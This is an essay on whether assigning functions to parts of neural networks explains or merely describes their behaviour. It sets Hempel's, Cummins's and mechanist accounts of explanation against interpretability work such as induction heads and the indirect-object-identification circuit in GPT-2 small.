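# Do the functions assigned to parts of a neural network explain its behaviour or only describe it?

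## Network parts, the functions assigned to them, and what counts as explaining

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network and tries to connect it with what the network does. Researchers often report that a part of a network has a particular function, for example that a neuron detects curves or that an attention head copies a name. Such claims are called function attributions. Biologists make similar claims about hearts and kidneys, and philosophers have long disagreed about what such claims achieve. Carl Hempel doubted that naming a part's function explains why the part is there, but others have developed several accounts in which functions do explain.

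The term "mechanistic interpretability" is ambiguous in a similar way. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish a strict use of "mechanistic", for work that finds the causes of a network's output among its internal states, from a loose use that covers any inspection of a model's internals. Work that is mechanistic only in the loose sense might produce only a well-organised description.

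### What a language model consists of

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. It calculates these probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions, using numbers called weights that are set during training. Developers don't choose each weight themselves, but choose a procedure that gradually adjusts billions of them to improve predictions on the training text. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Nobody assigns a function to any particular part in advance, so researchers have to work out afterwards what functions the parts have, if any.

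Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token starts as a list of numbers, a vector, and every layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and from multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of neurons and work within a single position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the heads to routers. For each token, a head computes how well a "query" vector made from that token matches a "key" vector made from each earlier one. It then adds a mix of "value" vectors to the stream, weighted toward the best matches.

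A neuron is simpler. In the basic design its activity is

a = f(w · x + b)

where x is the current vector in the stream, w and b are weights, and f is a fixed function that keeps low totals at or near zero. The neuron then adds a × v to the stream, v being another list of weights. The list w settles what makes the neuron active, and the list v settles what its activity contributes. Since everything goes into one sum, any later part can respond to what any earlier part has added. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

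Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so it is awkward to assign functions to them. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns of activity, often spread over many neurons, that they take to stand for one property of the input or output. A neuron is part of the architecture, but a feature is, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses. Confusingly, researchers also use "feature" for the property itself, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The pattern and the property are different things, since the pattern may occur when the property is absent.

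A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which researchers treat attention heads and MLP blocks as points in a graph, draw a line wherever the output of one can affect another, and look for a small part of the graph that is responsible for the behaviour. One much-studied circuit continues repeated text. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an attention head called an induction head attends to the token that followed "cat" the first time, which makes "sat" more probable. Millière and Buckner use this circuit as a model case in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. "Component" here means any of these parts, from a single neuron to a whole circuit.

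### How researchers assign a function

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide interpretability work into three steps: splitting a network into components, describing what each one does, and testing the descriptions. They treat a description as a hypothesis until it has passed a test, and complain that researchers have often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

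Researchers can describe a component by what makes it active (an input-side description) or by what its activity then changes (an output-side description). To produce an input-side description, they run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the component is most active, and look for what those passages share. Another language model often writes the label. To produce an output-side description of the neuron above, a researcher can combine v with the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores, and see which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Or the researcher can set the neuron's activity to a high value and record how the predictions change.

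Some components promote the same words that activate them, but others promote something different. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Only the two facts together suggest that it contributes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

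They also tested how well each kind of label describes a component's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted a label and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the component more on average. For the output test, a judge model saw three batches of text, one generated while the experimenters amplified the component and two while they amplified others, and had to match the label to the right batch. On features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, labels drawn from activating passages passed the output test 49.2% of the time and labels drawn from token scores 56.5%, where guessing would give about 33%. Labels from activating passages did better on the input test, passing 85.6% of the time for neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 71.2% for labels from token scores. A label that correctly describes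 what activates a component can evidently still be wrong about what the component then does. The output test is limited because amplification pushes a component to unusually high values, where its effect may differ from its effect in normal operation.

Labels from activating passages can also depend on which texts the passages come from. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on the language model BERT in which people read dramatically different meanings into the same direction of activity when the examples came from different collections of texts. Attempts to improve on these labels often use four other methods.

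Probing means training a small separate classifier to predict some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples, which would hardly show that the pond represents the word.

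Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what changes. If the model gets worse at a task, the component affected performance on that task, but this doesn't establish that it has a particular role in it.

Activation patching copies activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". If copying one component's activity from the France run into the Germany run makes the model answer "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. This comparison does not reveal information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

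Sparse autoencoders are small networks that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few patterns at a time. They supply candidate features but do not assign functions to them, and their reconstructions lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4's language modelling fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation when researchers replaced the model's activity with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million patterns.

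### Three questions about one neuron

A standard way to label a neuron is to look at the passages that activate it most. Suppose a researcher finds that these passages contain phrases such as "14 July 1789" and "due on 3 March", and labels the neuron "detects dates". Someone interested in that label might be asking at least three different questions.

The operation question is how the model produces some behaviour. Suppose the model continues "The treaty was signed on 4 May" with a year. Experiments might show that the neuron becomes active when a month name is next to a small number, that its activity raises the scores of years, and that ablating it makes the model much less likely to supply a year. These findings would be a fair part of an answer.

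An account of how the neuron operates would not answer the presence question, which is why the model contains this neuron at all. Training may have shaped the neuron because predicting years after dates reduced errors on news text. It may instead have shaped the neuron to handle numbered headings in legal documents, with the response to dates arising as a by-product. The finished network could behave identically in both cases. Knowing that date prediction was useful in training also doesn't show how the neuron operates, such as which later components respond to its output.

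Suppose the neuron is also active on "3/4 cup of flour". The failure question is what would count as the component doing its job badly. Being active on the recipe is a mistake if the neuron's job is detecting dates, but correct if its job is detecting small numbers in a fixed format. Ablation and patching can establish exactly how the neuron affects the model's predictions about flour, but not whether its activity there is a mistake.

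The verb "detects" makes this hard to avoid, because a detector can give false alarms. Millière and Buckner note that, on mainstream philosophical theories, a pattern of activity represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and can misrepresent the thing. Standard probing tests only the first condition. Deciding what counts as an error need not settle whether the pattern carries the information or influences behaviour in the right way. A company that uses the neuron to find deadlines in contracts has good reason to call the recipe a false alarm, whatever training shaped the neuron for.

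### Three standards for an explanation

An entry in a bird guidebook can be accurate without explaining anything a biologist wants explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* uses such an entry as an example of the "merely descriptive", but notes that theories of explanation disagree about how description and explanation differ. Three of those theories set quite different conditions for the date neuron's assigned function to count as an explanation.

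Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argue in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. The deduction must be valid and must depend on the laws, and the premises must be testable and true. For example, when a thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. This can be deduced from the rates at which glass and mercury expand when heated, and the fact that the glass warms first. An adequate explanation of this type could have been used to predict the event if someone had worked it out beforehand. Many everyday explanations don't meet this standard. People may say that a car overturned because a tyre burst, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

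"Detects dates" falls short in the same way. It would have to be replaced by two generalisations, such as that the neuron's activity exceeds 2 whenever a month name precedes a number below 32, and that the model gives years a combined probability above one half whenever the neuron's activity exceeds 2. Together with the fact that this prompt ends in "May 4", these imply that a year is highly probable. The second generalisation is very likely false as it stands, because other components also affect the prediction.

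The standard also looks too easy to meet. Given the weights and the prompt, a patient person can deduce the model's exact output without mentioning dates or what the neurons do. Millière and Buckner think this derivation is useless for explaining why the network behaves as it does in a given context. A defender of Hempel and Oppenheim could reply that one network's weights are particular facts, not laws. Either way, calculating an output seems different from understanding it. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* makes the general point with a barometer, whose readings predict sunny weather but do not explain it.

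James Woodward bases his account of explanation on interventions instead of laws. An explanation must let us answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions, about how the outcome would change if someone altered the factors cited and nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain this outcome, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. The generalisation behind an explanation need not hold everywhere. Hooke's law, that a spring's force grows in proportion to its stretch, fails once the spring breaks, but it still explains the spring's behaviour within the range where it holds.

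Under this standard, the date label implies predictions that experiments can test. If the neuron responds to dates, it should stop activating when "4 May" is changed to "4 men" and stay active when the date is written as "04/05". Halving its activity should lower the probability of a year by a roughly predictable amount. If the activity disappears when "May" becomes "may", the neuron also depends on capital letters and the label needs correcting. A list of activating passages doesn't test these predictions. Once someone has run the experiments, the label can explain the neuron's role, but only within the range they covered, perhaps English news text and little else.

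Mechanists think an explanation must do more than show that one thing reliably depends on another. A drug trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. The heart pumps because its chambers contract and relax, its valves block backward flow, and these operations are precisely timed. Even a reliable law may only state what needs explaining. For example, in one stage of cellular respiration, cells make at most three molecules of ATP, which stores energy, for each unit of oxygen they use. Biochemists explained this ratio by finding that the main ATP-forming reaction occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends with the formation of water.

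By that measure, "detects dates" is at best a placeholder. Craver warns about filler terms such as "encode" and "represent", which name an activity without saying how it happens, and "detects" is surely another. Filler terms do no harm as long as everyone remembers that they mark a gap. To fill this one, a researcher would have to show which earlier components bring the month and the number together, how the weights in w combine them, and which later components turn the neuron's contribution into a year. The account would also have to describe the components this network actually uses, because a description of a circuit that could produce years is only what Craver calls a how-possibly model.

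Researchers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Some want a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that induction heads would not meet this standard, because describing them leaves out how the model identifies the repeating pattern. Craver holds that the amount of detail needed depends on what the explanation is for, but that which details are relevant is a matter of fact.

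All three standards fit the operation question most easily. The presence question is about why the neuron exists, so the laws, interventions or mechanisms would have to concern training. None of the standards fits the failure question well, because a complete account of how the neuron responds to "3/4 cup of flour" would meet any of them without settling whether the response was an error.

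## The case that a function statement only describes

Biologists and anthropologists often answer the question of why something is present by naming its function. They say, for example, that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood. In *A lógica da análise funcional*, the Portuguese translation of his 1959 essay "The Logic of Functional Analysis", Hempel concludes that such answers explain much less than they seem to. His examples are hearts, neurotic symptoms and rain dances, but his objection concerns the form of the argument, so it also applies to attention heads.

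Hempel suggests that to call circulation the function of the heartbeat is to say that the heartbeat causes circulation and that circulation secures something the animal needs. Circulation delivers nutrients and removes waste, and an animal can't work properly unless something does this. The definition has to mention a need because a heartbeat also causes heart sounds, and producing them is not its function. Hempel describes functional analysis as studying a part's role "in keeping the given system in proper working order" (quoted in McLaughlin 2000, *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science*).

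On this reading, a function statement meets Hempel's requirement for general laws because it relies on two, one about what heartbeats cause and one about what animals need. It fails as an explanation because these laws don't imply that an animal has a heart.

### From a need to a part

Hempel sets out the supposed explanation as three premises and a conclusion. The table shows these for his example and for the induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

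| Step | General form | Heart | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | At time t, system s works adequately in circumstances c. | The animal is healthy in its usual surroundings. | The model continues repeated text correctly. |
| (b) | In c, s works adequately only if condition n holds. | It is healthy only if its blood circulates. | It can do this only if something copies earlier text. |
| (c) | If s had part i, n would hold as a result. | A beating heart would circulate the blood. | An induction head would copy earlier text. |
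| (d) | Therefore s has part i at t. | The animal has a beating heart. | The model has an induction head. |

The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise (c) states only what would happen if the part were there. Something else might produce the same result. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. For example, rain would make the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, since someone may have washed it.

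A network could copy text in other ways. If the repeated passage were always 20 words long, an attention head that always looked back exactly 20 words would continue it perfectly without comparing any words. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, need not have attention heads, so if it continues repeated text, it may do so by different means.

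The sociologist Robert Merton calls such alternatives functional equivalents. Hempel points out that biologists have a similar principle of "multiple solutions", since different organisms, some closely related, perceive light in different ways.

### Two attempts to save the inference

The inference becomes valid if premise (c) states that only this part would meet the need. Some functionalists did make this kind of claim, such as the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who held that magic met a need that nothing else in early societies could meet. Hempel thinks that such claims are usually false. A rain dance, for example, may hold a scattered group together by giving its members regular occasions to meet, but some other ceremony could do that too. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) describes the result as a dilemma, because the argument is invalid with the original premise and the stronger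 premise that would make it valid is typically false. For example, surgeons can keep blood circulating with an artificial pump in place of the heart.

A functionalist could still protect the stronger premise by making it true by definition. Hempel imagines a group that replaces its magic with better technology and a modified religion, and goes on prospering. This looks like a counterexample to Malinowski, but someone could reply that the group has changed so much that it is no longer the same kind of group, and that magic was indispensable to the original kind. If this reply is always available, no observation could count against the claim. The same could happen with a network if someone insisted that a model which looks back 20 words isn't "really" continuing repeated text. Hempel's remedy is to specify the circumstances c beforehand, so that everyone knows what would count as an equivalent.

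Surveying many models may not supply the stronger premise. Suppose researchers examined 50 models that continue repeated text and found an induction head in every one. They could then deduce that the 37th model has an induction head from the true statement "All these models have induction heads". But Hempel requires a law, and this statement may be true only because of which models the researchers chose. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, gives the example of a refrigerator in which all the apples are yellow because its owner likes golden delicious. The generalisation is true, but it doesn't explain the colour of any apple, and a red apple wouldn't turn yellow if someone put it inside. To treat the survey result as a law, researchers would need some reason to expect it to hold for models with other designs or training texts.

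The other attempt is to say that a function could make a part's presence probable, though not certain. Hempel accepts explanations that only make an event very probable. For example, a boy catches mumps because he played for hours with a friend who had it, although not every exposed child catches it. But Hempel doubts that a function can explain a part's presence in this way, because one would have to list all the functional equivalents and give each a probability, and he sees no way of doing this for systems of magic.

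His doubt seems weaker for neural networks. Nobody can rerun the history of a society, but researchers can train a small model 100 times from different random starting weights and count how often an induction head appears. If one appeared 95 times, that count would be a good reason to expect one in the next model. Knowing that induction heads are useful for copying would add little, because the rival mechanisms are useful for copying too.

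Hempel also guesses that the original inference seems convincing because people who ask why a part is there already know that it is there.

### The weaker conclusion

Premises (a) and (b) do imply that n must hold, because the system is working and can't work without it. So at least one member of the class of functional equivalents must be present. For example, if a dog is healthy, something must be keeping its blood moving. Hempel considers this kind of inference sound but rather trivial.

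The conclusion is more informative if we know what the class contains. If the circumstances exclude artificial hearts, and a working heart is the only other thing that could circulate a dog's blood, then the dog has a working heart. Hempel says this extra knowledge is generally not available.

Suppose a standard transformer reads "lamp seven orbit glue lamp seven" and predicts "orbit", and does equally well on thousands of other random strings. It can't have memorised them all, so it must be using the earlier part of each string. Only attention heads carry information between positions, so at least one must take part. We can know this without looking inside the model, but we can't tell which head it is, or whether any head compares the current word with earlier ones, as an induction head does. The conclusion that a head takes part comes mostly from knowledge of the architecture, much as the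 conclusion about the dog came from knowledge of what can pump blood.

### Prediction

Hempel expects explanations to predict as well, but functional analysis can't predict that a particular part will be present, for the reason already given. Even the weaker conclusion is hard to apply to the future, because premise (a) is that the system is working at the time in question. For example, a person with severe anxiety may need a symptom, or some other means of controlling the anxiety, to function. We can't predict that the person will develop one, because they may break down instead.

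Someone who starts training a new language model is in the same position. The model would need some means of copying to continue repeated text, but that doesn't guarantee that it will acquire one, and it may remain bad at repetition. Hempel allows only the conditional prediction that if the model does come to continue repeated text, it will contain something that copies.

Many functionalists went further and argued that a society needed leadership and that a political boss therefore emerged. Hempel replies that this inference requires a further law that, within certain limits, systems of this kind tend to develop whatever they need. He calls such a law a hypothesis of self-regulation, and thinks researchers could use functional analysis to make real predictions wherever they had established one.

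### "Need" and "adequate working"

The premises must also state something that observations could show to be false. Hempel gives the example of entelechies, the non-physical agents that some biologists once credited with restoring injured organisms. These biologists had no laws for when an entelechy would act or what it would do, so they couldn't use entelechies to predict or explain anything. Magnetic fields can't be directly observed either, but physicists have laws for how strong the field around a wire will be and how far it will turn a compass needle.

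"Need" and "adequate working" can become just as empty. Malinowski defined needs as conditions for survival. But when we say that adults need a certain amount of a vitamin each day, we usually mean that they need it to be healthy, and researchers may disagree about what a healthy society is. The anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown suggested that a society in disharmony will struggle back towards health, except in rare cases where destructive forces overwhelm it. A defender of this claim can explain any collapse by saying that the forces were overwhelming.

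Hempel's solution is to specify a range of states, R, and count the system as working adequately only while it stays in R or returns to it. Needs and functions are then relative to R. In the copying example, R might require the model to give the correct next word a probability of at least 0.9 throughout the second half of a repeated random string. Anyone could then test whether ablating a particular head takes the model outside R.

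Cummins argues that for something to be in working order just means that it can perform its functions, so Hempel has explained the functions of parts by assuming functions of the whole. Reading "working order" as life and health avoids this circularity, but it wrongly implies that sex organs have no function in salmon that die as a result of reproducing. Choosing R by stipulation avoids these problems, but then almost any effect can count as a function. Cummins notes that the heart's activity keeps the circulatory system from being entirely quiet, which would count as a function if someone chose an R that requires noise.

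More precise terms would not make the original inference valid. Hempel says explicitly that his verdict depended on the form of the argument. Even if R is exact and all three premises are true, the model may copy text without an induction head.

### What functional analysis is good for

Hempel recommends that biologists and sociologists keep functional analysis but treat it as a programme of research. "Every trait serves some need" is a poor law, because it is either false or too vague to test, but it may be good advice about what to look for. In biology, he says, the useful work has been finding out how particular processes keep an organism going, physically and chemically, and within what limits.

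McLaughlin calls this use of functional analysis uncontroversial and says it works in two directions. A biologist can start with a structure in the cell, such as the mitochondrion, and ask what it does, or start with a task, such as converting energy, and look for a structure that performs it. Interpretability researchers can do the same. One may notice a head with an odd attention pattern and ask what it contributes. Another may reason that repetition requires copying and search for a head that copies. The search would be sensible even though this reasoning doesn't prove that such a head exists.

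### When the part is in plain view

Interpretability researchers seldom rely on the inference that Hempel attacks. They have the model's weights and can record the activity of every head, so they don't have to infer that a copying mechanism exists because the model needs one. They can check whether a head attends to the word after an earlier match, whether its output raises the probability of that word, and whether the model gets worse at repetition without the head. If all three are true, the fact that another mechanism could do the same job doesn't show that this model uses it.

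Hempel's objection therefore leaves the operation question open. A researcher who has found an induction head may still have explained how the model repeats text, but the word "function" doesn't supply that explanation. Hempel makes a similar point about the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed. The inventor's purpose may help to explain why the governor is there, but we need the engine's construction and the laws of physics to explain why it works. For the head, the corresponding facts are its weights and its connections to the rest of the model.

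The objection is relevant to the question of why a part is present in the network. A researcher who has watched an induction head copy text many times may still not know why training produced that head instead of another way of copying.

### The assumption Hempel shared with his opponents

Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, tried to defend functional explanation against Hempel's objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Nagel took "the heart has the function of pumping blood" to mean that, in animals organised as vertebrates are, circulation occurs only if there is a heart. Since these animals do have circulation, it follows that they have hearts. Nagel knew about functional equivalents, but replied that he was concerned with actual living systems, not everything logically possible. But some people now live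 with artificial hearts, so even in actual living systems circulation can occur without a natural heart.

Cummins considers restricting the necessity claim to normal circumstances, which would exclude surgery, but objects that the left kidney would still be a counterexample. Its function is to remove waste from the blood, yet it isn't necessary for this in normal circumstances because the right kidney is working too. A model with two induction heads would be similar. If each head copied text and the model could copy with either one alone, neither would have the function of copying under a definition that required necessity.

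Cummins thinks Hempel and Nagel share a deeper mistake. Both assume that we assign a function to a part to explain why the part is present. Hempel finds that functions explain this badly and concludes that they explain little, while Nagel tries to make them explain it better. Cummins argues that even a valid deduction of the part's presence from its function wouldn't explain why the part is there. One can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall. Circulation is likewise an effect of the heart and doesn't explain why the heart is there.

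He also suggests why the assumption is tempting. Biologists rightly reason from functions to parts. If a plant is carrying out photosynthesis, they can reasonably conclude that it contains chlorophyll, because chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of photosynthesis. But the chlorophyll helps explain the photosynthesis, not the other way round. Similarly, a researcher who sees a model continue random strings may reasonably guess that it has an induction head. If the guess is right, the head helps explain the repetition, which was only evidence that the head was there.

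Cummins makes an exception for things that people put in place deliberately. The upright part of a sundial is there because someone believed its shadow would show the time. If a stone fell into that position and people later used it to tell the time, its usefulness doesn't explain how it got there. An induction head in a language model is like the fallen stone in this respect, because nobody placed it there.

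Unlike Cummins, Mossio and colleagues take the function of the heart to be relevant to explaining why hearts exist and have the structure they do. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* mentions one possible reply to Cummins, that a structure's presence can be explained without citing its causes, but doesn't adopt it. Even if the explanation must cite causes, as Cummins demands, function may still be relevant. What an induction head does now can't have caused it to be there, but what an earlier, weaker version of it did during training might have.

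Cummins proposes using functions to explain what the whole system can do, instead of why a part is present.

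## The case for causal roles: explaining a capacity by the work of its parts

According to Cummins, assigning a function to a part means saying what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, and the function explains that capacity. We reason from the part to the whole. For example, vertebrates with a beating heart, connected in the usual way, have circulating blood. This dog has such a heart, so its blood circulates.

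Functional equivalents are not a problem for the causal-role account. The heart pumps blood in this animal even if an artificial pump could do the same work in another. Likewise, each kidney can have the function of removing waste even though the animal could manage with only one.

### Analysing a capacity

Cummins contrasts two ways of explaining what a thing can do. Some capacities follow directly from a general law. A cork released under water rises because water pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, and the cork weighs less than that. This explanation doesn't need to mention the cork's parts. Other capacities are easier to explain by breaking them down. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task, and the tasks are done in a certain order. A worker may be able to do many things, but his function on the line is whichever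 of them we cite in explaining how the line makes the product.

The causal-role account defines a part's function relative to a capacity of the whole system and an analysis of that capacity. Suppose that A is an analysis of how a system s is able to do ψ. Relative to A, part x has the function of doing φ in s if x can do φ in s and A adequately explains the system's ability to do ψ partly by citing x's ability to do φ. "The heart is a pump" sounds true without qualification only because people usually have circulation in mind.

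The capacity doesn't have to benefit the system. Cummins says biologists would still explain flight by what the wings do, even if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive. So he doesn't need the standard of "adequate working" that gave Hempel so much difficulty.

Cummins needs a way to exclude silly analyses. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds combine into a characteristic noise, and the heart makes the noise throb. This is true, but it seems a poor reason to say that the heart's function is to throb audibly. Cummins answers that an analysis is more worthwhile the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complex the organisation that connects the two. The noise analysis only explains a sound by adding up smaller sounds. An account of how a machine solves logic problems by storing ones and zeros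 is much more worthwhile, because it depends almost entirely on how those simple operations are organised. Cummins admits that this makes functions a matter of degree.

### Roles inside mechanisms

An analysis could meet these conditions and still be only a how-possibly model. A programmer might explain how a language model completes a sentence with the right name by drawing a flow chart with three boxes: find the names, cross out any that occur twice, output what is left. The steps are simple and organised, but the language model may work differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins's later work adds a second stage to the explanation, in which researchers show that a physical structure has the capacities the analysis lists.

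Craver places causal roles inside mechanisms. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, reproduces Craver's diagram, which shows a system's activity at the top and the activities of its parts below. A part's function is the role its activity plays in producing what the system does. To establish that function, researchers must find the part, show what it does, and show how its place and timing connect it to the other parts.

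Mechanisms can also be nested. Williams and colleagues point out that a nerve cell's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but a biologist can explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Similarly, an induction head's query and key vectors help explain how it copies.

### How GPT-2 small picks out a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to do all this for a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each and was small even for 2022. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". The researchers called this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. They chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it, shown in the three-box flow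 chart.

They measured performance by subtracting the score for "John" from the score for "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work, and sorted them into seven classes.

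| Class | Position and attention in the example | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | At "went", attend to the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
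| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the final "to", attend mostly to "Mary" | Raise the score of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to names | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | At the final "to", with varied attention | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

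The researchers worked backwards from the output. They mainly used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends along some routes but not others. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If "Mary" then lost much of its lead, the head had been affecting the output directly. They found three heads for which this effect was especially clear.

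To check that these heads copy names, the researchers took the model's early vectors for various names and calculated what each head would add if it attended perfectly to a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Next, to find what directs the name movers' attention, they patched only the routes into the name movers' query vectors. They found four heads, the S-inhibition heads, whose removal from those routes made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Using the same procedure one step further back, they found the heads that detect the repeated name.

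### How closely the circuit matches the model

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit on its own by ablating everything outside it except the MLPs. They replaced each ablated head's activity with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names. They used this average instead of zero because later parts of a network may rely on a head's usual level of activity. Averaging removes the information about which name occurs twice but still indicates that a name belongs in a certain place.

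Faithfulness requires the right name's average lead in the circuit to be close to its average lead in the whole model. The two differed by 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the model's lead.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out much of what the model uses. If a model had two identical circuits, either of which could produce the answer alone, a researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score. The completeness criterion is meant to detect such omissions. The circuit and the model should still perform alike after researchers ablate any set of heads K from both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found sets that gave a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead.

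Minimality requires that every head in the circuit make a difference in at least one condition. To test each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing the tested head as well would change the result. Every head passed, but removing some of them changed the result by only about 1% of the original lead.

More than one circuit can get a good faithfulness score. A smaller circuit, without the negative and backup heads, matched the model's performance about as well as the full one. The smaller circuit was easier to prove incomplete, but the worst-case search showed that both were incomplete. The explanation also covers little of what the MLPs do. Ablating any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of these later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task.

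### Changed prompts and other tasks

If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, it should have trouble when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk. The model then gave the wrong answer, "John", a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The prediction succeeded, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

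The model still usually got the answer right. The three-step procedure can't explain this, because it would cross out both names and leave nothing to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit alone on such prompts and compared its margin for the right name with the full model's.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
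|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| With "Mary was happy." added | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| With "Mary sat on a bench." added as well | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it came from, which Nainani and colleagues traced to the way it was tested. The original prompts never contain a second "Mary", so the circuit has no route from a second "Mary" to the heads that detect repeats. When researchers ablate every route outside the circuit, those heads can detect only the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads then suppress "John" every time. In the intact model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

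Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. The new circuits contained every head of the original and added only connections from the extra words. Their connections overlapped with the original's by 92% for prompts with one added sentence and by 85% for prompts with two. The original heads therefore remained in the circuit, and most kept their functions, but together they did not carry out the procedure proposed for the original circuit.

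Even the order of the names in a prompt can matter. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analyses the same task in terms of features and largely agrees with the account based on heads. But it finds subtle differences between prompts that begin "Mary and John" and prompts that begin "John and Mary", which earlier work had treated as one case.

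Some of the heads also do the same job in another task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and compared it with the one that model uses to answer questions about coloured objects. In a typical prompt, the model reads a list containing a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads for one task, 25 were also among the most important for the other. Mostly the same heads do the final copying in both tasks, of a name in one and a colour in the other.

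The circuits differ mainly in what guides the mover heads. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads direct the movers' attention away from the wrong word, while in the colour task other heads direct it towards the right one. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the name circuit, accuracy on the colour questions rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as one would expect from the name circuit. This result would be hard to explain if the assigned jobs were only labels for activity on one set of prompts.

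### Philosophers who think this explains

Millière and Buckner warn against the re-description fallacy, the mistake of trying to settle how a model does something by saying that it multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. Both descriptions are true of GPT-2 small whatever the prompt, so neither can explain why it favours "Mary" over "John" here. Millière and Buckner add that ablation is a weak guide to what a part does, partly because networks spread information over many components and disabling one may disturb the rest. Researchers therefore have to test a proposed circuit by replacing particular pieces of it and checking the output.

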